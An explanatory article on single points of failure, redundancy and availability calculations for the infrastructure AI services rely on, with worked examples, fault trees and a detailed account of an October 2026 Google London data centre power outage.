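# Single Points of Failure and Redundancy in the Infrastructure AI Systems Depend On

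## What is a single point of failure, and what does an AI system depend on?

A single point of failure is a part that stops the whole system if it fails, because nothing else can take its place. Engineers use the term for bridges, power grids and supply chains as well as computers. It applies to artificial intelligence because an AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing on its own. To answer a question or steer a machine, the model needs chips, electricity, cooling, networks, stored data, and usually a company whose staff keep all of this running. Most of these are outside the users' control, and several are outside the control of the company that built the system.

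### Critical dependencies, and ones that can wait

A single point of failure is a critical dependency with no working substitute. Google's *The Calculus of Service Availability* defines a critical dependency as one whose malfunction causes a matching malfunction in the service that relies on it. Mains electricity is a critical dependency of a desk lamp, for example. Every data centre depends critically on electricity, but a particular cable is a single point of failure only if no second cable, battery or generator can take over from it.

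Many dependencies are not critical. *Availability*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, distinguishes hard dependencies, whose interruption directly interrupts the system, from soft ones, whose failure the application compensates for. A chatbot that can search the web has a soft dependency on the search engine if it still answers when the search fails. Careless design can turn a soft dependency into a hard one. If the chatbot waits for a reply from a search engine that has stopped responding, the failure of an optional feature stops the whole service.

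Dependencies also differ in how long a system can run without them. When the power goes out, a lamp goes dark at once, while a freezer keeps food cold for some hours. AWS's *Static stability* distinguishes the control plane, the software that creates and changes servers, from the data plane, the servers doing the work. If the control plane fails, running servers carry on, but customers can't add new ones to meet higher demand or replace a dead machine. AWS therefore advises customers to have spare capacity already running.

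A part can be a single point of failure even if it rarely breaks. *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026), an account by an OpenAI engineer, describes a database with one main server that records every change and nearly 50 copies that only answer look-ups. If a copy dies, its traffic goes to the others, so the copies could fail fairly often without doing much harm. If the main server dies, the whole service suffers, which is why Zhang calls it a single point of failure. Yet the database was available 99.999% of the time and had only one incident of the highest severity in twelve months.

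### Backups, and how they fail

The usual remedy is redundancy, which means having more components than normal operation needs, so that some can fail without stopping the system. A spare tyre is one example, and the many copies of ChatGPT's database are another. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guide from the US standards agency, lists diversity as a separate technique, in which the components differ so that a single fault is less likely to make them all fail (a common-cause failure). They can differ in design, network path or supplier. Two spare tyres with the same manufacturing defect are redundant but not diverse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a more diverse arrangement, in which the company runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

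A related idea is the failure domain, the set of components that one fault can take down together. All the houses on one street transformer form a failure domain, as do all the servers on one power strip. Backups help when they sit in different failure domains, but distance alone doesn't guarantee that. Google's engineers advise that two different systems in nearby places may be better than the same system in two distant ones.

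When a component fails, a person or an automatic system has to move its work to a backup. This is called failover, as when a hospital's generator takes over in a power cut. ChatGPT's main database server has a "hot standby", a constantly synchronised copy that OpenAI can promote to replace it. Google's engineers want failover to be automatic wherever possible, because by the time a person has come online to trigger it, the outage has probably used up all the downtime allowed for the service.

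Backups can also spread a failure. In a cascading failure, the loss of one part overloads or disables others. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its reliability handbook, gives an example with two clusters of servers. Cluster A handles 1,000 requests per second. When cluster B fails, A receives 1,200, which is more than it can manage. Its servers run out of resources and start to crash, so A completes well under 1,000. The chapter also describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests per second and starts to collapse at 11,000. Cutting the traffic to 9,000 almost certainly won't save it, because most of the servers are down and the few that restart receive all the traffic. If a tenth of them are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 for the service to recover. Two clusters can therefore back each other up only if each has enough spare capacity for the other's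 work.

Graceful degradation means continuing with reduced function after losing a dependency. A stopped escalator still works as stairs. An overloaded search engine can limit its search to the part of its index held in memory, which quickly gives a slightly worse answer. OpenAI sends database look-ups to copies of the database, so look-ups continue when the main server is down, although nothing new gets saved. Google warns that fallback code that almost never runs often fails, and suggests regularly running a few servers near overload to test it.

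### The layers

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, called AI "a five-layer cake" at Davos in January 2026. Quartz listed the layers as energy, chips and computing infrastructure, cloud data centres, models and applications. That is a reasonable map of what the industry has to build, but it leaves out data and people, and an AI system can fail for want of either. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, do include data, next to models, programs and infrastructure. For the purpose of finding what can stop a system, seven layers are more useful:

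- Power and cooling. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack of servers. Racks of AI chips now commonly exceed it, so their operators need liquid cooling as well as electricity.
- Chips, and the factories that replace them. Sheh and Geappen point to Nvidia's reliance on a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan.
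- Networks: the links between chips, the links between data centres, and the public internet out to the user. Operators often can't tell which internet companies carry their traffic, as AWS's *Availability with dependencies* notes, so they can't know how reliable this part is.
- Cloud services, such as rented storage, databases, login systems and the control plane.
- The model provider. Many products with AI inside them send each request to a model that another company runs.
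- Data: the training text, the documents a model looks up, the history of a conversation, the readings from a sensor.
- People, including the engineers who answer alarms, the staff who check outputs and the driver who takes the wheel.

The same company can supply several layers. Google makes some of the chips that run Claude, rents out cloud servers, and offers Claude to its cloud customers. Seven listed suppliers may therefore be only four companies. Google's engineers count a shared component once, no matter how deep it sits or how often it appears, because a single failure of that component is enough to bring the service down.

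Some dependencies go unrecorded. Sheh and Geappen imagine a clinic's tablet that runs medical record software. An update gives the tablet a keyboard with AI-enhanced predictive text, and the clinic now relies on an AI system that nobody there chose.

### One question to a chatbot

A question typed into a chatbot on a laptop travels over the home WiFi to an internet provider, and both need the local power grid. Together, these systems are much less dependable than a well-run data centre. Users therefore couldn't tell 99.99% availability from 100%, which is why Google aims for 99.99% for most of its services.

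When a question arrives, software checks who is asking and then fetches the conversation so far, which the model needs as context. According to Stanford CS145's *How Postgres Handles OpenAI's 800 Million Users*, a teaching case, each question requires one write to the database and hundreds of reads. A cache, a fast temporary store in front of the database, handles most of the reads. If the cache fails, all the reads go to the database at once.

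A load balancer then picks a group of servers. Large models don't fit on one chip, and Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more. Each answer therefore needs all the chips in a group at the same time, along with the links between them and power and cooling for every chip. If the question is about today's news, the model may also call a search service that belongs to another company. The answer comes back over the same networks, and the service saves it to the database.

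People take part in this only when something breaks. In Google's worked example of a 99.99% service, the on-call engineer then has five minutes to start investigating and ten more to fix the problem.

Most links in this chain have substitutes. The user can switch from WiFi to a phone connection, and the load balancer can pick another group of chips. The account system and the main database server are harder to replace. For a small company whose product calls the chatbot's model, everything past the internet connection is a single dependency, the model provider.

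### Training a model, serving it, and putting it in a machine

Training and serving depend on the layers to different degrees. Training produces a model by adjusting its numbers over weeks or months on thousands of chips that work in step. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model for users. Cruzes rates training as more demanding than serving on cooling (extreme, against moderate to high) and on networks (very high, against high). Training is also much less portable, because chips that must stay in step can't be far apart, whereas an operator can run copies of a finished model in several places as long as they are near the users.

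On the other hand, a training run has no users waiting for a response, so it can stop for an hour and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. The operator loses time and money, whereas an hour-long chatbot outage leaves all of the chatbot's users without service.

A driverless car has to react faster than a reply from a distant data centre can reliably arrive, so it carries its own computer and has no other site to fail over to. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) gives examples of failures in similar machines: AI chips on board trains overheat in summer heatwaves, railway inspection robots cut missions short when their batteries drain, and controllers in electric vehicles reset when the voltage dips. The examples come without failure rates, but they show that the weak points are long-familiar engineering problems.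 Stopping is also more dangerous for a car than for a chatbot, because a car stopped in the fast lane is a hazard. After a failure, the car needs enough working parts to pull in safely.

| Layer | Training | Serving users | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Critical, at one site | Critical, but other sites can take over | Critical, and on board |
| Chips | Thousands in step | Tens per copy, many copies | The on-board computer |
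| Networks | Critical between chips | Critical out to users | Helpful; the car should drive without them |
| Cloud services | Storage for data and checkpoints | Critical: accounts, history | Updates, which can wait |
| Model provider | Usually the company doing the training | Critical for products built on another company's model | Updates, which can wait |
| Data | Collected in advance | Conversation history, searches | Critical: live sensor readings |
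| People | Repairs | On-call engineers | A driver or remote helper, if there is one |

### Three ways a dependency limits a system

The obvious kind of single point of failure is a component whose failure stops the system. These outages are disruptive, but everyone can see them, and redundancy and failover exist to deal with them.

A dependency can also make a system's output worse without warning, as happened to Anthropic in August and early September 2025. On August 5, it began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Some users were affected much more than others because the system tended to send their follow-up questions to the same wrong server. Meanwhile, a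 bad configuration on the TPU servers occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third problem came from a latent fault, one already present but hidden, in the software that translates Anthropic's code for TPUs. Engineers exposed it when they removed a workaround, thinking they had already fixed the cause.

Claude kept answering throughout, and the model itself hadn't changed. Anthropic's own tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and user complaints prompted the investigation. Running on several kinds of chip confined the two TPU faults to one part of the fleet, but it also made the symptoms differ from platform to platform, and the reports looked like random noise. Sheh and Geappen list both "silently degraded" and "unavailable" among the ways an AI meeting summariser can go wrong, and in a summary of a doctor's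 appointment, silent degradation is surely the more dangerous.

Finally, a dependency can limit how much a system does even when the dependency is working perfectly. Cruzes points out that a site without electricity or cooling can't use its chips, however many it has. OpenAI's database is limited because all writes go through one server. That server must also send a log of every change to each of the nearly 50 copies, so adding copies indefinitely would eventually overload it. OpenAI has stopped adding new tables to this database and is moving write-heavy work to other systems.

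Reaching a capacity limit can cause an outage. The database's one top-severity incident of the year came with the launch of ChatGPT's image generator, when more than 100 million people signed up within a week and writes rose more than tenfold. A hot standby would help little, because it would face the same load. Zhang describes how such overloads get worse as requests time out and the software retries them, adding to the load. To guard against this, OpenAI limits the rate of requests at several points before they reach the database, rejecting some so that it can answer the rest.

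## How is the effect of a dependency calculated?

Engineers usually express the effect of a dependency as hours of outage per year. They estimate the share of time each part works, combine those shares according to how the parts rely on each other, and convert the result into hours. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication. Getting accurate figures for the parts and finding out which of them fail together is harder.

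Suppose a company's staff use an AI assistant to ask questions about internal documents. The assistant needs five things to work, and it stops if any one of them stops. The figures in this example are invented.

| Dependency | Availability | Hours down per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model API, the connection to another company's language model | 99.5% | 43.8 |
| Cloud region, the data centres that run the assistant's own software | 99.95% | 4.4 |
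| Login service | 99.99% | 0.9 |
| Document database | 99.9% | 8.8 |
| Network | 99.99% | 0.9 |

### One component

Availability is the share of time that a component works. It depends on how long the component runs before it fails (mean time to failure, or MTTF) and how long it then stays broken (mean time to repair, or MTTR):

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

In AWS's example, a component that fails every 150 days and takes an hour to recover is available 99.97% of the time. Repair time runs from the start of the malfunction until users see normal behaviour again, so it includes the time before anyone notices the malfunction.

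Availability depends only on the ratio of repair time to time between failures. The assistant's model API could reach 99.5% by failing for an hour every eight days or so, or by failing once a year for nearly two days. Staff would experience these very differently, but the formula gives the same result. Halving the repair time also improves availability as much as doubling the time between failures, and it may be cheaper. Mogul, Isaacs and Welch (2017) make this argument from their work at Google in *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures*. They cite an incident at the internet company Cloudflare, in which a leap second made time appear to run backwards. The anomaly lasted one second, but Cloudflare needed 90 minutes to restore service.

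### Components that must all work

Pick a random moment in the year. The chance that the model API is working is 0.995. If the cloud region fails independently of the API, it is up in 99.95% of those moments, so the chance that both are working is 0.995 × 0.9995. Each further dependency multiplies the result again:

0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9999 × 0.999 × 0.9999 = 0.9933

The assistant is therefore available 99.33% of the time and down for about 58.6 hours a year, before counting any bugs of its own.

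The hours in the table add up to 58.7. This is slightly too high because it double-counts the rare moments when two things are broken at once. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a manual for NASA engineers, note that adding never underestimates the total, however the failures are related.

For a chain like this, assuming that outages are independent does little harm. The assistant would be down for 58.7 hours if no two outages overlapped, and for 43.8 hours if every other outage fell within one of the model API's. The true figure must lie between the two, and assuming independence gives an estimate close to the worst case. But with backups, wrongly assuming independence can make the estimate far too optimistic.

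### The rule of the extra 9

*The Calculus of Service Availability* works backward from the availability a service should have to determine how reliable its dependencies need to be.

A service that aims for 99.99% availability can be down for 0.01% of the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 53 minutes. Suppose it has five independent critical dependencies, each available 99.999% of the time. Together they can cause 26 minutes of downtime a year, which leaves 27 minutes for the service's own faults. Google's engineers suppose that the service runs as five separate parts and has one full outage and three outages of a single part in a typical year. These add up to 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 full outages, so each full outage can last about 27 / 1.6 = 17 minutes. The alarm takes two minutes to go off, which leaves the on-call engineer only the fifteen minutes described earlier.

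If the five dependencies were each 99.99% available, like the service itself, they would cause about 263 minutes of downtime a year, five times what the service is allowed. Google's rule of thumb is therefore that a critical dependency needs one more 9 than the service that relies on it. Google reasons that a typical service has five to ten critical dependencies and that its owners are willing to let them use perhaps half of the permitted downtime, so each dependency gets between a tenth and a twentieth of the total.

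Suppose the company wants its assistant to be available 99.9% of the time, which allows 8.8 hours of outage a year. If five dependencies share half of that equally, each can be down for about 53 minutes a year, which means it must be available 99.99% of the time. The login service and the network just meet that requirement. The document database would use the entire allowance by itself, and the model API is down for fifty times its share. The company can find ways to keep going without the weaker dependencies, or it can promise less, which Google's engineers consider often the correct choice. A target of 99% would allow 87.6 hours of outage, leaving about 29 for the assistant's own faults after the dependencies' outages.

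### Why a shared dependency counts once

In practice, many services rely on the same few components, so the availability a dependency needs does not rise by another 9 with each layer. The mistaken belief is that a dependency's dependency needs two extra 9s, and the next one down needs three. *The Calculus of Service Availability* attributes this mistake to a model in which every service relies on ten others that nothing else uses, so that four layers contain 1,111 separate services.

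Suppose that the login service and the document database run in the same cloud region as the assistant. A regional outage stops all three at once, so the calculation should include the region's 99.95% availability only once, which gives 58.6 hours of outage a year. Including it once for each of the three would count the same hours three times and give 67.3.

The correction works only if the other figures exclude the region's failures. A login service that runs in one region can't be available 99.99% of the time if the region is available only 99.95% of the time, so the 99.99% figure must count only the service's own faults. Suppliers don't always make clear whether their figures include the region's failures, and mixing the two kinds of figure counts some outages twice.

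### Backups and spares

Now the company signs up with another model provider, and the assistant can use either one. It lacks a model only when both APIs are down. Each is down with probability 0.005, so if they fail independently, both are down with probability 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025. In general, for independent components that can each do the whole job:

availability = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

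where a₁, a₂ and so on are the availabilities of the components. The pair of APIs is available 99.9975% of the time, so the assistant is without a model for 13 minutes a year instead of 43.8 hours. Its total downtime falls from 58.6 hours to 15.1.

Nearly all of the remaining 15.1 hours of downtime comes from the four dependencies that still have no backup, so adding a third provider would barely help. AWS's *Availability with redundancy* calculates that a component with the same 99.5% availability is down for about four seconds a year if it has two spares. A third provider would therefore save the assistant another 13 minutes a year, at roughly the cost of the previous backup.

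Systems often need more than one working copy. Many databases, for example, run on three machines and accept changes only while at least two can agree on them. Say a system has n machines, needs k of them working, and each is down with probability q. The chance that exactly j machines are down is C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j machines out of n. The system works as long as no more than n − k machines are down, so its availability is the sum of these terms from j = 0 to j = n − k. This is called the k-out-of-n formula.

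The assistant's document database could reach its 99.9% availability in this way with three machines that are each available 98.2% of the time. All three are up with probability 0.947, and exactly one is down with probability 0.052, for a total of 0.999. Two machines, either of which could do the job alone, would reach 99.97%. The three-machine database does worse because it stops when any two machines fail, and there are three such pairs.

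When failures are rare, the unavailability of a system with s spares is roughly C(n, s + 1) × qˢ⁺¹, because the system fails when s + 1 components are down. AWS applies this reasoning to whole data centres. A service that needs ten servers at peak times could run ten in each of two zones, which are groups of data centres built to fail separately. Or it could run five in each of three zones and survive the loss of any one with fifteen servers instead of twenty. AWS presents the three-zone layout as both cheaper and more available. By the formula, though, three zones are about three times as likely as two to leave the service with fewer than ten servers, because any of three pairs of zones can fail. They are much less likely to leave it with none. Which layout is more available depends on whether half capacity counts as working.

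### When one cause stops every copy

All of these backup calculations assume that copies fail independently. *The Calculus of Service Availability* gives the example of data stored in three places, each available 99.9% of the time. If the copies failed independently, the data would be available 99.9999999% of the time. According to Google's engineers, actual availability is far lower because some faults, such as a failure in the network linking the sites, affect several copies at once, though it is still much higher than 99.9%.

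The simplest way to include such common-cause failures is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into two groups. A fraction, beta, comes from causes that stop every copy together, and the rest happen to one copy at a time. If a component is down with probability q, then for a pair:

probability that both are down = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

For the assistant's two model APIs, q is 0.005. If beta is 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.0005 to the probability that both are down, and coincidental failures contribute 0.0045², or about 0.00002. The assistant is then without a model for 4.6 hours a year, instead of 13 minutes if the APIs failed independently, and its total downtime is 19.4 hours instead of 15.1. The total would be 15.5 hours at a beta of 0.01 and 36.8 at 0.5. At a beta of 1, the backup doesn't reduce downtime, and the total returns to 58.6 hours.

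With beta at 0.1, adding a third provider would save only about ten minutes of downtime a year, because the shared causes would presumably stop that one too. Stamatelatos and colleagues show the same effect with three parts that each fail one time in a thousand. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a billion. If 1% of failures have a shared cause, all three fail together about one time in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often.

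Beta is the hardest of these numbers to measure. The nuclear industry has probably tried hardest, because reactors rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the records that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the US nuclear regulator. It uses a close relative of beta, the share of failure events that disable a given number of components at once. When motor-driven pumps failed to start, about 1.1% of the events disabled two pumps. The share was 3.5% when the cause was environmental, such as heat or vibration. The share varies considerably between types of equipment, so a value measured on pumps is a poor guide to strainers and an even worse one to software.

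Recorded common-cause events at American plants also fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020. This is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that it will make estimates harder. The regulator asked the laboratory only in the 2024 fiscal year to explore whether operating records could supply such estimates for digital control systems. Anyone who sets beta for two AI providers has even less evidence and is guessing. The providers might fail together because they rent from the same cloud company, use the same faulty software library, or face the same surge in demand when a third provider goes down.

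### A backup has to work when called

The parallel formula also assumes that the assistant detects a failure immediately and switches without trouble. If the switch fails one time in ten, the assistant is down for about 4.4 hours a year, about the same as with a beta of 0.1.

An idle backup can also break without anyone noticing. Stamatelatos and colleagues give a formula for such latent faults. If a standby component develops faults at a rate λ and its owners test it at intervals of T, it is broken for about ½λT of the time, or more precisely ½λT / (1 + ½λT). The ½ is there because a fault goes undetected for half the test interval on average.

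Suppose the assistant calls the backup API only in emergencies, and something breaks the connection about once a year, such as an access key expiring or the provider retiring the model. With monthly testing, these faults make the backup unusable about 4% of the time, on top of the provider's own outages. Even if the main and backup APIs have no shared causes of failure, the assistant is then down for 16.8 hours a year instead of 15.1. If the company tests only once a year, the backup is broken a third of the time, and downtime rises to 29.6 hours. Sending a few of each day's questions to the backup would reveal most such faults within hours.

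Redundancy also adds components that can fail in their own ways. Brooker (2019) warns in *When Redundancy Actually Helps* that redundancy "can harm more than it helps". Brooker, an AWS engineer, had just joined the team behind Amazon's network storage service when it suffered a major disruption in 2011. Full recovery took more than two days. The service relied heavily on its network to copy data, and adding a second network had seemed a good way to make it more available.

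### Fault trees and cut sets

Five dependencies are easy to keep track of, but real systems can have hundreds, some with backups and some sharing components several layers down. Engineers use fault trees to map these dependencies. They write the failure they care about at the top, list its immediate causes underneath, then the causes of those, and stop when they reach parts they have data for.

Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to "think small". If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. A burst main outside the house may be the real cause, but an analyst who jumps straight to it could miss a closed valve in between.

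Each group of causes sits under a gate. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the probabilities roughly add. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, so the probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. With the backup API, the assistant's tree looks like this:

- A member of staff gets no answer (OR)
  - The cloud region is down
  - The login service is down
  - The document database is down
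  - The network is down
  - No model is available (OR)
    - A shared cause stops both APIs
    - Both APIs fail separately (AND)
      - API A fails
      - API B fails

A cut set is a set of failures that together cause the event at the top. It is minimal if removing any one member would prevent that event. If the region and the login service both failed, the assistant would stop, but either failure alone would stop it, so the pair isn't minimal. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member.

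Before the company added a backup, the assistant had five minimal cut sets, each with one member. Now it has six: the region, the login service, the database, the network, the shared cause, and the two APIs failing separately. Only the last has two members, so there are still five single points of failure, because the shared cause replaced the model API. The shared cause is a much smaller risk, though, and the tree shows where to look for it.

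Analysts then rank the parts by importance. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe four measures of importance, including the Fussell-Vesely importance. A part's Fussell-Vesely importance is the sum of the probabilities of all the minimal cut sets that contain it, divided by the total probability of the top event. Each share in the table is the contribution of one cut set.

| What fails | One model API: hours per year | Share | Two APIs, beta 0.1: hours per year | Share |
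|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only model API | 43.8 | 74.6% | – | – |
| Both APIs, shared cause | – | – | 4.4 | 22.5% |
| Both APIs, separately | – | – | 0.2 | 0.9% |
| Document database | 8.8 | 14.9% | 8.8 | 45.0% |
| Cloud region | 4.4 | 7.5% | 4.4 | 22.5% |
| Login service | 0.9 | 1.5% | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| Network | 0.9 | 1.5% | 0.9 | 4.5% |

If the company uses one model API, the model provider causes three-quarters of the downtime, and the company would be wasting its money on a better database. Once it adds a second API, the database causes nearly half of the remaining downtime. A perfect backup for the database would then cut total downtime from 19.4 hours to 10.7, whereas a third model provider would save ten minutes.

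According to the handbook, less than 20% of the basic events in many past fault trees contributed more than 90% of the probability of the top event. The parts' contributions also tend to fall into groups that differ by factors of ten or more, so the ranking often stays the same even when the figures are imprecise. Even if the company were wrong by a factor of two about every number in the first column, the model API would still rank first.

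Fussell-Vesely importance is low for anything that rarely fails. The login service scores only 1.5%, yet the assistant is useless without it. Another of the four measures, risk achievement worth, accounts for this by measuring how much the probability of the top event rises if a given part is certain to fail. For any single point of failure, that probability rises to 1. The company might rank its spending on repairs and backups by Fussell-Vesely importance, and use risk achievement worth to decide which parts need an emergency plan.

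### What the calculation misses

The availabilities are usually the least certain figures in the calculation. If the model API is available 99% of the time instead of 99.5%, the assistant with one provider is down for 102 hours a year. If the API is available 99.9% of the time, the assistant is down for 24 hours. A company that has never measured its provider's availability could easily be wrong by that much. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank records of the same part in actual use as the best source of failure data and standard reference handbooks as the worst. For the assistant, the best source is the company's own log of failed requests.

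Many people instead use the availability percentage promised in the supplier's contract. AWS cautions that such figures are estimates and that suppliers often do better than they promise. A system built on two or three services that each promise 99.99% can reach 99.99% itself, although multiplying the promised figures gives a lower result. AWS concludes that the calculated maximum is only a rough order of magnitude.

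Very small probabilities deserve the most suspicion. Stamatelatos and colleagues call results of one in a billion or lower "fictitious" and say they generally show only that the analyst has overlooked a more likely way to fail. Google's theoretical nine 9s for three copies of a file implies a failure probability of one in a billion. Stamatelatos and colleagues also report that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back, which discouraged NASA from making further numerical risk estimates until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

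Unknown shared causes are harder to fix than bad figures, because an analyst can't add a dependency to the tree without knowing about it. *Hunting for Risky Dependencies* (Klein and Klein, 2024) describes how Google found some of its hidden dependencies. In early 2022, its engineers discovered that the Google Pay page that shows users their past purchases was fetching merchants' details from an internal Google Maps data store. The store had never been meant to serve the public, and its owners didn't know that Google Pay relied on it. Google's investigation found about 30 services in Search, Ads and Commerce that depended on internal Maps systems in the same way.

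In an earlier incident, a queue that was supposed to shield business owners from trouble in the Maps moderation system turned out to use the same database as that system. When the database slowed down, 12% of merchants couldn't create a new listing. Klein and Klein recommend labeling each request with its origin so that engineers can see every service a user's request touches. This requires access to all of those services, which a company renting a model doesn't have.

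A long record of good service is also a limited guide to rare failures, because the next fault may not resemble the earlier ones. Mogul and colleagues observe that in a system approaching 99.9999% availability, almost every outage is of a new kind. Google's networks had at least 103 previously unknown outages in about two years.

The calculation also treats every part as either working or broken. Mogul and colleagues describe a router that reported a nearly idle link as completely full. The control software slowed the servers' traffic to relieve the link, and kept slowing it because the reported load never fell. Some servers risked losing their connection while every service involved counted as available. For the assistant, a model that takes two minutes to reply is effectively down, but the provider may record each of those requests as a success. The calculation also ignores answers that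 arrive on time but are wrong, including when both models give the same wrong answer.

Partial failure can also make the product rule too pessimistic. Suppose the assistant keeps copies of the most popular documents and can answer 80% of questions without the database. A database outage then affects only one question in five, so the 8.8 hours of downtime are equivalent to about 1.8 hours of full outage. Mogul and colleagues conclude that multiplying probabilities can mislead in both directions because of such measures and unknown correlations.

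The effect of an hour of downtime also depends on when it happens. If the company's staff work 2,000 hours a year and outages fall evenly over day and night, they would notice only about 13 of the original 58.6 hours. The true number is probably higher, because overloads tend to happen when many people are using a service. AWS suggests measuring the share of requests that succeed instead of the share of time the system is up, which gives more weight to the busy hours.

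## Why do data centres lose power despite duplicate supplies and generators?

A large data centre usually has batteries, diesel generators and two connections to the grid, so it should keep running through an ordinary power cut. It loses power when one fault disables several of these at once, or when a fault occurs while one of them is out of service for repairs. Both happened at Google's London site in October 2026.

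### From the grid to the servers

Electricity usually arrives over two separate cables, called feeds. If both fail, a battery system called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over within milliseconds and typically lasts a few minutes. In that time, a controller has to detect the loss of mains power, start the diesel generators, wait until they run in step, and operate the transfer switches, which move the building from one source to another. The generators can then run for as long as fuel keeps arriving.

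A data centre needs both its batteries and its generators to work during a long power cut, because the batteries can't last the whole time and the generators can't start instantly. If the batteries hold in 99% of power cuts and the generators start in 95%, the site survives only 94% of the long ones.

Engineers describe spare equipment relative to N, the amount that a site needs. Suppose a hall needs four generators. An N design has four, an N+1 design has five, and a 2N design has eight, in two separate groups of four with their own cables and switchboards. If each generator fails to start one time in fifty, the k-out-of-n formula gives these results:

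| Design | Generators | Chance that the hall has too little power |
|---|---|---|
| N | 4 | 7.8% |
| N+1 | 5 | 0.38% |
| 2N, each group separate | 8 | 0.60% |

N+1 does slightly better than 2N here, with three fewer generators. But the five generators in an N+1 design often share a switchboard, and if it fails, none of them can deliver power. The second path in a 2N design protects against this.

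Redundancy labels describe a site with all its equipment in service. If each of two feeds needs two weeks of maintenance a year, the site has no spare feed for four weeks, or about 8% of the year.

### London, 20 October 2026

The London site houses one of the three zones in Google's London region. Google Cloud's *Multiple services were experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) describes the site's grid supply as 2N, meaning that every critical load has complete duplicate power paths. On 14 October, staff found problems during a quarterly generator test and opened the circuit breaker on feed B for repairs, leaving feed A to supply the whole site.

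At 06:53 on 20 October, an underground cable outside the site failed and feed A lost power. The batteries took over, but the generators never received a signal to start.

Two controllers, one active and one on standby, were programmed to start the generators only if neither feed had any voltage. The voltage sensors were on the grid side of the breakers. Feed B's cable was still live up to its open breaker, so the sensors detected voltage even though that feed couldn't power the building, and the generators didn't start. The standby controller didn't help because it ran the same logic and used the same sensors.

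Staff then tried to switch the site to another source remotely, through the controllers, but the false reading blocked that too. They turned to a third grid connection, which they had to connect by hand, but the batteries ran out at about 07:00, before they could finish.

| Source of power | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Feed A | Cable fault outside the site |
| Feed B | Live, but staff had opened its breaker for repairs |
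| Generators | No start signal |
| Batteries | Ran out after about seven minutes |
| Standby grid supply | Staff connected it by hand at 07:54 |

On paper, the site could lose power only if all five sources failed. The fault tree looks different once it includes the controllers:

- The data halls lose power (AND)
  - Feed A fails
  - Feed B's breaker is open
  - The generators don't start (OR)
    - The generators themselves fail
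    - The controllers register a live feed that isn't connected (AND)
      - Feed B's breaker is open while its cable is live
      - The controllers don't check the position of the breaker
  - Staff can't connect the standby supply before the batteries run out

Feed B's open breaker removed one source of power and also stopped the generators from starting. The minimal cut set that caused the outage therefore had four members: the cable fault, the open breaker on a live cable, the controllers' logic and the slow manual transfer. The logic was a latent fault, and the manual transfer would always have taken longer than the batteries lasted. Once staff opened the breaker, a cable fault on feed A was enough to cause an outage, so feed A was a single point of failure.

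A complete blackout would probably have done less harm, because with both cables dead the sensors would have detected no voltage and the controllers would have started the generators. Multiplying the chances of losing each source, as if they were independent, would not have revealed this fault. In the beta-factor model, beta was 1 for this fault because anything that misled one controller misled the other.

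Power returned to the data halls at 08:20, after 80 minutes. The outage lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes because storage devices had lost power without shutting down properly and had to recover before anything else could safely use them. Engineers began letting traffic back in at 11:45, and by 13:08 they had 99.5% of the virtual machines, the rented computers that customers use, running again.

Google has since corrected the controllers and tested the generators under the full load. Its new emergency procedure covers manually restarting the generators and switching supplies before the batteries run out. The site's staff practise it twice per shift. Google also froze planned maintenance at similar sites and set out to check the controllers there.

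### How a failure in one zone reached the others

The other two London zones kept their power, and Google designs its regional services to survive the loss of one zone, but some customers in those zones still had trouble. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that customers of the online bank Revolut couldn't pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours. The outage also disrupted the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales.

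One reason was a surge in demand. When one of three zones fails, the other two can take over its work only if each zone normally keeps a third of its capacity free. In London, software and customers moved their work to the surviving zones within minutes, and those zones ran short of capacity. Some customers who had prepared to switch zones couldn't, because there was no room for their machines.

Control systems that spanned the zones also failed. Some kept sending requests to the failed zone and waiting for replies until the requests timed out. Google's AlloyDB database service took up to 95 minutes to start some failovers because the notification that triggers them came late. Cloud SQL, another database service, started its failovers immediately, but many depended on disks that keep a copy in two zones. The disk service's detection system didn't handle the unusual order in which the zone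 failed, so most of those databases recovered only when the disks did, at about 09:00.

Other failures happened because copies of data were in the wrong place. Apigee X, a Google product that manages traffic between programs, keeps three copies of its data and needs at least two available to work. The copies should have been in three different zones, but a scheduling mistake had put two in the zone that lost power. Apigee X returned errors for 7 hours and 19 minutes.

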